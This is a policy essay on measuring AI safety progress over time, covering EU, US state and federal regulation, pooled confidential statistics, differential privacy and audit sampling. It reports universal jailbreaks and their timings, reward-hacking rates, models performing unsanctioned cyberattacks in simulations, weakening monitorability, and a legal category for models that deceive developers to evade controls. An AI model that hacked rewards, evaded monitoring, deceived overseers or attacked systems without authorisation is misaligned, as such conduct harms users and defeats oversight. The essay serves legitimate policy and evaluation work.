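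That last exemption is the closest the Code comes to a test of progress. To use it, a developer has to show that the new model scores no worse than a reference model on relevant benchmarks, and that it knows of no other difference that would increase the risk. OpenAI lists the same condition among its reasons for not updating a Model Report at the six-monthly review. So claiming that safety has held steady or improved reduces outside scrutiny, even though outsiders would want to check that claim. The exemption is defensible because retesting every minor update would waste scarce evaluators' time. But the benchmarks can be lightweight, and after a series of models that are each "similarly safe" to the last, the newest could differ in safety from the one that was properly tested.

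The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model through an interface or with access to source code, appoint independent experts to run such tests, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office could use these powers to give an old model and a new one the same prompts and determine whether the new one is safer, but the Act doesn't provide for regular public reports of such results.

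### California's public reports and confidential summaries

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier" developers, which train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

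With each new or substantially modified model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report, so part of a formerly voluntary document is now compulsory. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer whose testers got past the safeguards in 12 of 200 attempts on the old model and 4 of 200 on the new one could report just that it had tested its safeguards and found them adequate. It would not have to give the number of attempts, the margin of error or the previous model's result.

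Under the redaction rule, a developer may remove material from a published document to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. These requirements are useful because readers can see that something is missing and an investigator can later look for the original. But they apply only to redactions, so a company that leaves an awkward result out of a summary doesn't have to explain the omission.

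Developers send two kinds of document to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The first is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. This could be the most valuable filing, because it covers models that have no system card. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. The law doesn't require anyone to review the summaries.

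The second is a report of any "critical safety incident", which a developer must file within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
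- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

These definitions are hard to meet. On the public facts, the attack on Hugging Face could meet only the fourth, and even that is open to dispute. The EU's Code is broader here. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that involves a model, whether or not anyone is hurt.

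From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General will produce a similar report on disclosures by employees. Neither report has to cover the summaries of internal-use risk, so the most informative series of filings will not contribute to any published statistics.

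The incident report will be the first official yearly series on AI safety in California, but it is unlikely to show a trend soon. If the state counted three incidents in the first year and one in the second, the drop could easily be chance. Even if the underlying rate had stayed the same, four incidents would split at least that unevenly between the two years 62.5% of the time. With so few companies covered, readers might also be able to tell which one an anonymous entry describes.

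California's law is weakest on verification. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill provided for third-party assessments, which would have become yearly audits from 2030. The enacted law only requires developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and for failing to follow its own framework. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. A single Californian penalty is small compared with the maximum EU fine, which would be $600 million for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion.

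In practice, enforcement may depend on employees. California law protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. They know what the company left out of a published summary, which its readers cannot. Such reporting is a useful safeguard against lying but a poor way to find honest mistakes, because employees who trust a flawed test will not report it.

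### New York, Illinois and the plans for auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. Both laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and issue yearly reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and $3 million for later ones. A dedicated office with staff who read the filings would be an improvement on California, which relies on an emergency service with many other duties.

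Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring an independent auditor to examine the developer's account every year from 2028, whether or not an employee has complained. This is the most promising of the state laws for verification, but its value to the public will depend on how much of each audit is published and whether successive auditors apply the same standard.

Two California proposals from 2025 addressed who should audit AI models. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify models, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits. The certifying bodies would have had to report aggregated assessment results every year, which is closer to a public measure of progress than anything in SB 53. But a certifier that is paid by developers and can offer them legal protection has reasons to be lenient. AB 1405 would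 have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. That could make auditors more trustworthy, but the register would not provide information about the models they audit.

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that hired a weak auditor or kept the findings to itself would risk only its reputation, though an external auditor could still be valuable.

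### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and its cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements, which would vary with the developer's size.

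A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of licensed verifiers, likes that the verifiers would compete and could lose their licences for unreliable work. Its main complaint is that the government would need stronger tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. That seems right, since a verifier is most useful when it finds a weakness that nobody has exploited yet.

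The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and its prospects were unclear. In September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach the floor in December. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), while Trump remains president. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators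 were negotiating a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

Much of the argument is about what would happen to the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a clause of the FRONTIER Act that would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. These are the subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, which would leave more protective state laws in force.

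At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued for a harmonised national approach because conflicting state requirements are costly, especially for smaller firms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year freeze on state rules, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A national approach could also help outsiders, since a single national form would make companies easier to compare. But if Congress overrode the states and the federal audits arrived late or were weak, outsiders would lose the Illinois audits before seeing the first one.

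### Should the filings stay confidential?

Developers can make a decent case for confidential filings, and lawmakers have largely accepted it. The California Legislature justified exempting incident reports and risk assessments from public records requests by saying they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Another argument is that confidentiality encourages candour, because a safety team that expects journalists to read its quarterly summary will let lawyers edit it, and officials will learn less. Aviation regulators have long protected voluntary reports of near misses for this reason.

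Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outside evaluators with deeper access could work out details of a model's architecture, and that an evaluator with several clients may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. They say other industries handle such risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms, non-disclosure agreements and access logs. They think developers could do the same, though it would take some staff time.

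Those precautions address the objection to letting a checker in, but they don't settle what the public should see. A filing's description of an unpatched weakness should stay secret at least until the company has fixed it, but publishing counts of assessments, attempts and successes carries little such risk. A better argument for keeping the counts secret is that secrecy protects candour, since a company that must publish its failure rate has a reason to choose easier tests. But system cards already give companies that incentive, and the remedy is for someone else to choose or check the tests.

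### Which regimes could show a trend

| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | Who checks the developer's account | What could reveal a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force, with fines since August 2026 | The Commission, and outside evaluators with exceptions | Successive Model Reports, which only officials see in full |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue | System cards, and a yearly summary of incidents from 2027 |
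| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A new state office | The office's yearly reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Independent auditors, every year | Successive audits, as far as they become public |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | An external auditor | Whatever the companies release |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill in the House | Licensed independent organisations | Model cards and audits, if it passes |

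Officials at the AI Office in Brussels are in the best position to see whether a developer's models are getting safer, because they receive unredacted reports on successive models, can ask for more transcripts and can run their own tests. People outside the office see a summary and must rely on officials to notice any deterioration and act on it. California's emergency office will build up a similar series of reports on internal use, but it will have no power to run tests. Its reports will be less detailed, and the public will not see them.

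No regime yet lets outsiders reliably track safety progress over time. California comes closest today, because its law requires developers to publish a document for every major release and penalises false statements in it, but developers can still change their tests each time. Illinois could do better in 2028 if auditors report on the same measures every year and the results are public. California could also easily improve its law by requiring each transparency report to include the number of attempts and successes, the version of the safeguards, and the previous model's result on the same test.

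## Combining confidential results into published figures

Developers that refuse to publish such counts under their own names might still give them to an intermediary, which would combine them and publish only the overall trend. The public would learn whether failures were becoming rarer without any company having to disclose its own. California's anonymised summary of incidents will be a modest version of this. Pooling works well in aviation, where dozens of airlines contribute data, but is much harder in AI because there are few developers.

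### From separate results to one trend

An intermediary first has to collect the results. If each developer submits figures from its own tests, the average will combine results from different prompts, attackers and graders, and will be no more meaningful than those results. To avoid this, the intermediary can prescribe one test for everyone or run the test itself. Running it is more work, but prevents developers from submitting only their best run.

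The results then need a common scale. The share of attacks that succeed is the simplest, but the time or money an attacker needs is often more informative. Scores relative to human experts are easy to grasp but easy to misread. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, puts the best models up to 60% above its expert baseline in biology. The experts scored 38%, so the best models scored about 61%, which is impressive but still leaves many wrong answers.

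The scale also has to keep the same meaning from year to year. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a draft system for rating jailbreaks from different companies' models. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the system gives each jailbreak zero to three points for the capability an attacker gains, the range of uses, the ease of deployment and the ease of discovery. The capability gain is measured against what attackers can already do with other tools, so a jailbreak that scores two for capability in 2026 might score zero in 2028. This relative scoring suits a team deciding what to fix first, but the average rating could fall just because attackers had better alternatives. An intermediary that wanted to measure a trend would have to rate old and new jailbreaks against one fixed baseline.

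Limits on how much computing power an AI agent may use can distort a trend in a similar way. AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising the limit changes both the agent's measured ability and how fast the best models appear to be improving.

Finally, the intermediary removes the names and chooses which statistic to publish. Both steps are harder than they sound.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the most substantial public attempt so far to combine confidential results into published figures. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems and concentrates on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. Before the report, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Because AISI ran most of the tests itself, the report mostly avoids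 the problem of incompatible methods.

AISI names no models or companies in these results and withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. It says it wants to illustrate broad trends, not to compare developers. However, a determined reader could probably identify the models behind several of the results. Many of the charts plot each result at the model's release date, which is public, and only a few leading models come out in any month. One chart plots the models of six unnamed providers by how well they resist attacks and by their scores on GPQA, a science test whose results developers often publish.

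Several of the charts on dangerous abilities show the best result so far, so their lines can never fall, even if every new model is worse than the last. This is reasonable for dangerous abilities, since one very capable model is enough to create a risk. Charts of safeguards should instead show the worst result among current models, because an attacker who can choose between models will use the one that is easiest to break.

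For safeguards, AISI measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak, and found one in every system it tested. The time varied enormously:

| What AISI compared | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | At least ten times as long |
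| Other harmful requests and biological ones, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| A model with downloadable weights and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The first row shows the report's best-known result, a roughly fortyfold rise in the expert time needed. AISI's details of the two attacks make it credible. On the older system, the tester used a publicly known weakness and got answers to 98% of the harmful requests. On the newer one, the tester had to invent a complex attack, which worked on 89%. The two jailbreaks were therefore about equally useful to an attacker, although AISI checked only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were correct.

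AISI attributes the difference to extra layers of protection, such as real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It found little sign that safeguards improve by themselves as models become more capable. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. This fits what Ren and colleagues found for jailbreak tests in 2024.

### What two systems can show

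Results from two systems can show that one was much harder to break than the other, but not how fast safeguards are improving or whether the industry as a whole is improving.

One reason for caution is that the difference in search times could be due to luck. Suppose the two systems are equally robust and a search has the same small probability of finding a jailbreak in every minute. The search on the newer system would still take at least 42 times as long as the search on the older one in about 2% of cases. AISI tested many systems and presents this pair as an example, so the 2% understates how likely luck is to produce such a gap. Among ten equally robust systems, the slowest search would take at least 42 times as long as the fastest in nearly half of cases. The better evidence of a real difference is that a known attack was enough for one system, while the other required a new one.

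A difference between companies could also explain much of the fortyfold gap, since AISI doesn't say whether the same company made both systems. Its second comparison found at least a tenfold difference between two companies' recent models. If different companies made the earlier and later systems, the gap might partly reflect which companies AISI chose. If one company made both, the result is much stronger evidence of progress at that company. Keeping the companies anonymous therefore makes the result harder to interpret.

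The gain is probably larger than it looks, because AISI's team had six more months of practice. That should have made the team faster, yet it took far longer.

The trend should not be extrapolated. Another fortyfold rise over the next six months would have brought the time to about 280 hours, but in spring 2026 AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder. A leading model could therefore still be broken within a working day. This doesn't show that safeguards got worse, because the requests concerned cyberattacks, where safeguards are often weaker than in biology. OpenAI then updated its protections, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

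Expert hours may also become a less useful unit. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, the dollar cost of finding a jailbreak will be a better measure of a safeguard than expert hours.

### An average can improve when nobody does

Suppose three developers take the same test and have failure rates of 2%, 4% and 12%, an average of 6%. If the developer with the 12% rate then leaves the scheme, the next average could be 3%, and an official could truthfully announce that the average failure rate had halved, even though neither remaining developer had improved.

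This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in who is in the group. It is a serious risk in any voluntary scheme, since the company with the worst results has the best reason to leave. It can also make progress look like decline. If an intermediary persuades a reluctant company with weak safeguards to join, the average will get worse, even though the public now knows more and the models are no more dangerous than before.

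The mix of tests can have the same effect on a single model. AISI's expert broke one model in 10 minutes for ordinary harmful requests and in 5 hours for biological ones. The average time for that same model would be 68 minutes if a fifth of the test categories were biological and 155 minutes if half were.

The combined figure also depends on how developers are weighted. A simple average counts a developer with a few thousand users as much as one with hundreds of millions. If the developer with the 12% rate served 80% of users and the other two served 10% each, the average weighted by users would be 10.2%, not 6%. The weighted figure better describes the typical user's exposure. Neither average is much use for assessing the risk from a determined attacker, who can pick any of the three.

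### Working out whose result it is

Averages over a few companies can also reveal results that an intermediary promised to hide. Suppose three developers have an average failure rate of 8%, and the average rises to 9% when a fourth joins. The first three rates add up to 24% and all four add up to 36%, so if the first three haven't changed, the fourth must be 12%. Anyone who knows which company joined can therefore work out its failure rate.

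Rounding offers some protection. If the intermediary rounds both averages to whole percentages, the newcomer's rate could be anywhere from about 8.5% to 15.5%, though a journalist could still report that the newcomer was probably worse than the rest. Changes in the other companies' rates would add more doubt, but nobody can rely on that.

Participants can learn more from a published average than the public can, because they know their own results. If three developers have rates of 2%, 4% and 12%, the average is 6%, and the developer at 4% can calculate that its two competitors' rates add up to 14%. In a scheme with only two members, each can calculate the other's exact rate. Cryptographic methods can compute a total without any collector seeing the separate results, but they don't prevent these calculations, which use only the published figure and the participant's own result.

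Removing developers' names from combined results protects their confidentiality less when the pool is small, as pools of AI developers will be. METR, for example, covered four companies in a joint report.

### Why adding noise does not help

Differential privacy is the standard mathematical answer to this problem. The publisher adds random noise to a statistic so that nobody can infer much about any one contributor from the result, whatever else they know. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced the method in 2006, and the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census.

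More exactly, take two sets of data, D and D′, that differ only in one contributor's entry. A publishing method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

A smaller value of the number ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. At ε = 1, no published figure can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one version of a company's entry as with another. An outsider who sees the figure therefore learns only a little about how well that company did.

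The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Its scale must equal the largest change that one contributor could make to the statistic, divided by ε. If the statistic is an average of four companies' rates, each between 0 and 1, one company could change it by at most 1/4, so at ε = 1 the scale is 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

That much noise makes the figure useless. Half the time, the published average would be more than 17 points away from the true average. If the true average were 6%, the published figure would be negative about 39% of the time. To reduce the standard deviation of the error to one point, the intermediary would have to set ε at about 35. The published figure could then be over a thousand trillion times as likely under one confidential result as under another, so developers would have no meaningful protection.

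The intermediary could limit each company's influence by promising in advance to treat any rate above 20% as 20%. The typical error would fall from 35 points to 7, which is still larger than the average. Each yearly release would also reveal a little more about the companies' results. Five yearly figures at ε = 1 add up to a total ε of 5, so keeping the total at 1 would require five times as much noise in each figure.

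### How airlines pool their data

Many AI researchers would like to copy the system American airlines use to pool confidential safety data. The US Federal Aviation Administration started the system, called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), in 2007. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, holds and analyses the data. Airlines contribute recordings from their aircraft and voluntary safety reports from pilots and other staff. MITRE combines these with other sources, such as air traffic records.

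Analysts can then count warning signs across the industry, such as alerts that an aircraft is too close to the ground or to another aircraft. An airline can compare its own rate with the pooled rate but can't see a named competitor's rate. A board of government and industry members oversees what MITRE studies, and the rules limit the data's use in punishing airlines or staff. The results go mostly to participants and to a joint government-industry group that works on remedies, so ASIAS is a better model for learning from confidential data than for informing the public.

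Confidential results are easier to combine when there are dozens of participants. If 40 airlines have an average rate of 6% and one with a rate of 12% leaves, the average falls only to 5.85%, which still rounds to 6%. The departure barely changes the trend, and the rounded averages don't reveal the airline's rate. Differential privacy also becomes more practical. With ε = 1 and rates capped at 20%, the typical error is about 0.7 percentage points for 40 members, compared with 7 for four.

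Airlines also make millions of flights a year, so even uncommon events produce useful counts, and a flight is a natural unit for comparing airlines. Many fly the same types of aircraft, with similar sensors. AI developers have no agreed equivalent of a flight, and they change their models every few months. An AI version of ASIAS could still help developers learn from one another's incidents, but its averages would be less stable and less anonymous.

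### What can be done with a small group

Several simpler remedies are available, and most of them give up either some privacy or some information:

| Remedy | What it improves | Its weakness with few developers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed panel: compare only developers present in both periods | Removes the effect of joining and leaving | The panel shrinks, and may lose the worst performers |
| Ranges, such as "under 5%" | Make exact rates harder to work out | Hide real gains within a range |
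| Worst case beside the average | Stops good results from hiding a bad one | Helps participants deduce each other's rates |
| Delay before publication | Gives developers time to fix weaknesses | The models may no longer be in use |
| Counts of participants and withdrawals | Warn readers that the group has changed | Don't show how much the change matters |

A fixed panel corrects for a composition effect. In the example where the worst of three developers leaves, the other two averaged 3% in both years, so the panel shows no progress. But if the intermediary publishes that 3% beside the original average of 6%, anyone can work out that the missing developer's rate was 12%. The intermediary can prevent this by publishing the average change among the developers that stayed, which is zero, without their new average. Readers would then know whether the panel had improved but not how safe it currently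 was.

Publishing the worst rate has a similar drawback. If the three developers learn that the average is 6% and the worst rate is 12%, the developer whose own rate is 4% can calculate that its competitors' rates are 12% and 2%. It still doesn't know which competitor has which rate, though it may be able to guess. I would still publish the worst rate, because it matters most to an attacker's potential victims.

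Publishing the number of developers in each range helps readers notice when one leaves. Suppose the intermediary reports two developers under 5%, none from 5% to 10%, and one above 10%. If the developer above 10% leaves, readers see that the top range is empty and that only two developers remain, so they are less likely to mistake the departure for progress. However, ranges would hide a fall from 30% to 11% and make one from 10.1% to 9.9% look important.

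Every aggregate figure should be accompanied by counts of participants and withdrawals. These counts reveal almost nothing confidential, and membership is often public anyway. Delaying publication is more useful for protecting an unpatched weakness than for protecting a company's identity, since readers can do the same subtraction a year later. The delay also has to be short. Google released four versions of Gemini Flash between May and September 2026, so a report published a year after the tests would mostly describe old models.

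### The alternative is to name the models

With so few developers, it is often better to name them. Other testers already do this with publicly available models. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions to measure what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave this help for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. An average would have been meaningless because the cost was unknown for two of the models.

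An average can hide large differences between models, as results from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, show. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of reward hacking for several models: GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1% each, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The average of these five is about 24.5%, more than 20 percentage points from every model's rate. A single safety score for Google would also mislead, because its newer Gemini 4 Argon did best against prompt injection. Gray Swan says that it funds these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also does testing for developers.

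AISI has also published reports on individual, named models since 2024. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) compares that model with two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. With its cyber classifiers switched off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than the other two. This comparison is more useful for judging progress than the anonymous fortyfold figure, because readers know that one company made all three models and that the newest did worst on this measure.

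AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes a test in which models had to break into a simulated company network with no planted weakness. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A chart of success rates would show the two Astra models as equals, but the newer one typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, against 42.6 hours and $429 for the older. An anonymous trend line would omit these details and the equally informative caveats that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

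The best argument for anonymity is that naming developers could make them less willing to cooperate. AISI's access is largely voluntary, and a company that expects bad publicity may offer less. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring, since AISI published the jailbreak of GPT-5.5 under the model's name in spring and still tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a few months later. But outsiders can't see which tests a company declined or which findings an evaluator left out to keep its access.

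AISI promised regular editions of its trends report, but a second one had not appeared by early December 2026, and its website still promoted the first. AISI has instead published trends on single topics. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening. In a second general edition, AISI could keep the charts anonymous and still state which comparisons involve the same developer, how many developers took part, and which models it has already named elsewhere.

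Named tests of public models can't fully replace confidential access. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders warned the British prime minister on 30 November that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Evaluators such as FAR.AI and Gray Swan can't test these internal models without the developer's permission, and the developer can set conditions on what they publish.

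## How an outside evaluator checks a confidential claim

With permission, an outside evaluator can test models that the public never sees and read the records behind a published number. Much of the work resembles a financial audit, because it consists of following figures back to where they came from. Take the developer from the earlier example, which reports that attacks succeeded in 12 of 200 attempts on its old model and 4 of 200 on its new one, and keeps the transcripts confidential. A careful evaluator would check the second figure in seven steps, then do the same for the first:

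1. State the claim in a form that could turn out to be false. "Our safeguards are strong" is too vague. "Four of 200 attacks on this version, with the safeguards that customers have, produced a usable answer" is specific enough.
2. List the evidence that would refute it, such as successes that the grader missed, an earlier run with a worse result, or a difference between the tested safeguards and the ones in operation.
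3. Obtain access to the places where that evidence would be: the model, the grading rules, the logs of every run and the staff who ran them.
4. Rerun part of the test and add some new attacks.
5. Draw a random sample of transcripts and grade them again without seeing the original grades.
6. Trace the published number back to its records, then trace the records forward to the number.
7. Report how confident the conclusion is and what the evaluator could not see.

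Before negotiating access, the evaluator should list the evidence that would refute the developer's claim. Otherwise, the evaluator will tend to choose what to look for based on the access the developer offers.

Rerunning the test can expose a gross error in the claimed success rate, but it can't distinguish 2% from 3%. If the true rate is exactly 2%, another 200 attempts will produce between one and eight successes about 96% of the time.

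An evaluator has to trace results in both directions because each direction catches a different fault. Tracing the published "4 of 200" back to the transcripts shows whether that result really happened. Tracing forward from the log of all runs to the published results shows whether the developer left any runs out, for example by running the test ten times and publishing only the best result.

### How many transcripts to read

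Suppose the developer's grader got 5% of the transcripts wrong. The chance that one random transcript has the right grade is 0.95, so the chance that n of them all do is 0.95ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, n has to satisfy

1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

The evaluator therefore needs 59 transcripts. This number hardly depends on the size of the archive. It is the same for 20,000 transcripts as for two million, and falls only to 51 for an archive of 200. Rarer errors require a larger sample, and at an error rate of 1% the evaluator would need 299 transcripts. The EU's Code of Practice guarantees officials only five samples, which would include an error just 23% of the time if the error rate were 5%.

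These figures assume that the evaluator recognises every mistake. An evaluator who notices four out of five would need to read 74 transcripts instead of 59. One mistake isn't enough to estimate how common mistakes are, so an evaluator who finds one should read more transcripts.

Even a 5% error rate can be too high when the claim concerns rare events. If the grader got ten of the 200 transcripts wrong, and all ten were successful attacks that it recorded as failures, the true count would be 14 successes, or 7%. The new model would then look worse than the old one. With only 200 transcripts, the evaluator should read them all. With a larger archive, it makes sense to add a second sample of the kinds of answers that graders most often get wrong, such as harmful ones that open with a warning.

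The evaluator also has to draw the sample from a complete list of transcripts. If the developer chose which transcripts to hand over, the evaluator can't use a random sample of them to draw conclusions about the rest.

### New tests, reviews and compliance checks

Outside evaluators do several kinds of work that readers can confuse. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of new tests it had run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release. It had API access for ten business days and used five tasks. METR mainly asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It said that it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and had not assessed whether the model had particular alignment properties. The summary appeared in Anthropic's system card, where a hurried reader could mistake it for general approval.

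An evaluator can instead review the developer's own tests and reasoning. This can cover more than the evaluator could test in two weeks, but the evaluator starts from the developer's choice of tests. A review can also lead the developer to change the document. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published both its original review and an updated one written in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's text.

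A compliance review compares what a developer did with what its safety policy promised. The reviewer would ask whether the required tests took place before launch, whether the right executive approved the results, and whether the developer added the promised safeguards when a model crossed a threshold. The evidence is mostly minutes, messages and dated logs, so the review depends less on the unsettled science of testing models. However, a developer can comply fully with a policy that demands little. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as their own policies. Compliance reviews could become more common now that California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework.

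### What different levels of access allow

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which combine access to the model with information about it:

| Level | What the evaluator receives | What it helps to find | What it still can't exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | The model's answers, sometimes with its reasoning, and minimal information | Abilities and jailbreaks that the evaluator manages to trigger | Abilities that prompting failed to bring out |
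| AL2, "grey-box" | Some of the model's internal workings, and substantial information | Weaknesses that need better-aimed tests or more precise measurement | Abilities that appear only after further training |
| AL3, "white-box" | Full internal access, the ability to train the model further, and comprehensive information | Abilities that safety training has hidden | Dangers that nobody thought to test for |

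One example of grey-box access is seeing the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word. An evaluator can use them to calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer directly, instead of sampling tens of thousands of answers to show that it is very rare. The same answer in different words would need its own calculation, so this method supplements sampling.

Black-box access is more useful if it includes a "helpful only" version of the model with the filters off. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 may suit a minor update, AL2 a model with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 a release decision that depends on the result. They believe the levels correspond to what the EU's Code calls "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

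Time is a separate constraint. Evaluators' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 business days, and a longer period lets them debug their tests and design new ones. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to a model after an update replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests. Continued access would also help with measuring progress.

### How much confidence an audit can give

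An evaluator with white-box access can inspect every number in a model, but may still not know whether customers use that same model or whether another team has recorded a worse result. Brundage and colleagues address this with four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion.

At the first level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about one system. They can catch errors in the tests they repeat, but they can't rule out risks elsewhere in the company or important omissions in the information it provided. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.

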